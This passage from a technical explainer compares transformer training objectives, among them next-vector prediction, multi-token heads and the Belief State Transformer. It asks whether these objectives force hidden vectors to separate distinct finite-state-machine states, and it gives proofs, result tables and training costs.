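The second part measures the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and the third compares the token predictions from the two vectors. With a longer horizon, the MLP runs repeatedly on its own output, and the loss averages the errors over the steps. The transformer doesn't need the MLP after training.

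Suppose A and B share a vector and the next token is x. This token takes the machine from A to C, or from B to D. C and D need different vectors because their next tokens differ. But the MLP receives the same input in both cases, so it can't predict both vectors correctly. A and B therefore need different vectors. C and C' can share a vector because x leads from both to B.

Teoh and colleagues treat the actual next vector as a fixed target, so training can reduce this part of the loss only by improving the MLP or by adding the missing information to the vectors for A and B. It can't reduce it by making the vectors for C and D more alike.

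Training the model to predict just the next vector is enough to keep the states apart, even for the machine that repeats its opening p or q after five tosses. The vector after the last toss has to contain the opening token, because that token comes next. The vector before it has to contain the token too, or the MLP couldn't predict the vector after the last toss. The same argument applies at each position back to the start.

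The general proof uses the same backward induction. It assumes that the output head gives exactly the right next-token probabilities from $h_t$, and that the MLP predicts $h_{t+1}$ exactly from $h_t$ and $x_{t+1}$. The vector before the final token is then enough to predict that token. If $h_{k+1}$ is enough to predict everything after position $k+1$, then $h_k$ is enough to predict everything after position $k$, because the output head gives the probabilities for $x_{k+1}$ and the MLP computes $h_{k+1}$ from $h_k$ and $x_{k+1}$.

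Teoh and colleagues call such a vector a belief state. They use the term for any vector that contains enough information to predict the whole future, which is a looser meaning than an ideal observer's probabilities. A vector that recorded the complete history would qualify, and the MLP could update it by adding the latest token. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector is compact and gives no reason for C and C' to merge, although a small MLP and a narrow vector may favour dropping useless information.

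The theorem also sets no minimum distance between A and B. In an ordinary transformer, different inputs almost never produce identical activations, so strictly speaking the last vector already determines the whole history. The new loss matters because it requires that a small MLP can detect the difference.

The MLP must also have no access to earlier positions. Teoh and colleagues point out that if it could attend to the full history, it could look up the missing information there, and $h_t$ would not have to contain it. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, uses multi-token prediction with an additional module for each future token. Those modules include full attention, so predicting further ahead doesn't by itself force such a model to keep A and B apart in one vector.

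### Predicting from both ends

The Belief State Transformer has two encoders, one that turns the beginning of a sequence into a vector and one that does the same for the end. The model uses both vectors to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. Hu and colleagues train it on every way of choosing a beginning and an end, including an empty end.

They prove that if all these predictions are exactly right, the forward vector must contain enough information to predict the whole future. Starting with an empty suffix, the model can generate the last token, add it to the suffix, generate the token before it, and so on backwards. Throughout this process, its only information about the prefix comes from a single forward vector.

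The table shows which pairs of states can share the vector that the output head reads, if the model fits each objective perfectly:

| Objective | A and B | C and C' | RRXOR, first bit 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | can share | can share | can share |
| Next two tokens, separately | must differ | can share | can share |
| Next two tokens, jointly | must differ | can share | must differ |
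| Next token and next vector | must differ | can share | must differ |
| Belief State Transformer | must differ | can share | must differ |

### Do the states separate in practice?

Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers on random walks through Manhattan. All objectives except ordinary next-token prediction used a horizon of eight. The compression score again measures whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection alike.

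| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| Next vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the vectors occupy. The model trained on next vectors had the lowest rank and the highest compression, but neither measure shows that it separates different states, because merging states that should be distinct could also lower rank and raise compression. Joint prediction had the lowest compression, even though in theory it requires more distinctions than separate heads. This is possible because an objective can force different states apart without bringing routes to the same state together.

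Teoh and colleagues did not report sequence distinction, which tests whether a model separates different states. There may have been little to improve, since Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model already had a distinction recall of 1.00.

Zhong and colleagues measured how well models distinguish states, using the shortest-path routes on which ordinary training does badly. They compared training a model to predict the next token with training it to predict four or eight tokens through separate heads. They also tried adding a loss that pulls each head's internal vector towards the transformer's actual vector at the later position and towards the embedding of the correct token.

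| Training | State probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6% | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 |
| 4 tokens | 96.4% | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 |
| 8 tokens | 96.4% | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens, additional loss | 94.3% | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 |
| 8 tokens, additional loss | 96.7% | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 |

Multi-token prediction cut the linear probe's errors in reading the current intersection from the last layer by about half. But the models' outputs did not separate intersections better. Distinction precision fell, and recall stayed the same or fell slightly. Zhong and colleagues write that the additional loss preserves or even improves distinction precision, but both versions score below ordinary training, and at eight tokens the loss does not raise precision.

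The training data may explain the missing distinctions. The distinction test uses all legal continuations, but many of them never occur on a shortest path. A model that predicted the training routes perfectly could still give those continuations little or no probability. The test therefore can't show whether the next-token objective caused the missing distinctions.

The additional loss also differs from next-vector prediction in that the heads never receive the intermediate tokens. When several next tokens are possible, their best prediction is therefore roughly the average of the possible later vectors. In RRXOR, the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the first bit was 0 or 1. The average next vector can therefore be the same in both cases, so the loss doesn't force the model to represent the two states differently.

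The clearest evidence that the training objective affects which histories have similar vectors comes from Zhong and colleagues, who compared histories that share the token two steps ahead but not the next one. On random graphs, two-token training raised the average cosine similarity of these histories' last-layer activations from 0.051 to 0.232. In this experiment, histories moved closer together, but they did not test whether pairs like A and B, which have the same next-token distribution, move apart.

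Training on more future tokens can also blur states that should stay distinct. As the horizon grew from one token to four, similarity between histories with the same goal but different next positions rose from 0.11 to 0.30. Similarity between histories with the same goal and the same next position rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. On street-like graphs, however, similarity between histories with different next positions hardly changed.

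Teoh and colleagues found signs of longer-range information in models trained on simple children's stories. They froze each model and trained linear probes on its vectors to predict the tokens 1 to 20 positions ahead. Next-vector training gave the best predictions of distant tokens and did as well as ordinary training on the next token. The vectors therefore seem to contain distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token, but the results are averaged over all contexts, so they don't show which states the vectors separate.

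In another experiment, two-layer transformers tracked even permutations of five objects over 12 tokens. After training with the next-vector loss, the MLP received the transformer's vector for the first token and updated it using only the later tokens. It was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens, on which the transformer itself failed. The vectors evidently worked like the states of a machine with a consistent update rule. But each state in this task has its own correct output, so next-token training already had to separate the states.

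Hu and colleagues examined internal vectors on star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model is given the edges and a goal, then outputs the path from the centre to the goal. Small nonlinear probes could recover every future node from the Belief State Transformer's vector but only some from an ordinary transformer's. However, the ordinary transformer chose the first step at random, so it had failed to work out even the next token. Its vector lacked information that the model had never computed, which is different from merging states with equal next-token predictions.

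None of these studies tested directly for shared codes, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the structure of the learned representations. The closest result comes from Dedieu and colleagues' codebook model, where predictions had to pass through the code. Training that model to predict three colours instead of one made its learned map useful for planning almost every route.

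One could test this directly on TokFSM by placing a codebook on the last-layer vector, so that the output head and the next-vector MLP both receive only the code. Next-token training needs about 204 codes for a typical machine of this kind. Next-vector training should need at least about 420, because "40, then 5" and "12, then 3" would need separate codes even when 9 must follow both.

### What the changes cost

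Teoh and colleagues compared the drawbacks on language models with about 1.3 billion parameters. The table uses a horizon of one where it applies. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Objective | Perplexity | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 10.52 | 3.09 |
| Next vector | 10.83 | 3.09 |
| Several tokens, separately | 10.90 | 2.80 |
| Several tokens, jointly | 11.08 | 3.15 |
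| Belief State Transformer | not trained | 0.89 |

Next-vector training was as fast as ordinary training at this horizon, but slowed to 1.73 steps per second at a horizon of eight. Its perplexity corresponds to a next-token loss about 0.03 nats per token higher.

The Belief State Transformer took too much compute for Teoh and colleagues to train at this scale. On children's stories, Hu and colleagues' original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer and had a next-token loss of 1.013, compared with the ordinary transformer's 0.929. A later version shared one encoder for both directions, used only 2% of the possible pairs of beginnings and ends, and gave most of the weight to ordinary next-token prediction. It reached a loss of 0.926 and trained about four times more slowly than an ordinary transformer. The star-graph results come from the original version.

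When multi-token prediction raises next-token loss, part of the increase may come from a noisy training signal rather than from the additional distinctions taking up capacity needed to predict the next token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) splits the gradient of multi-token prediction into two parts. One pulls each head towards the model's own next-token predictions, and the other is mostly noise that interferes with learning, increasingly so in larger models.
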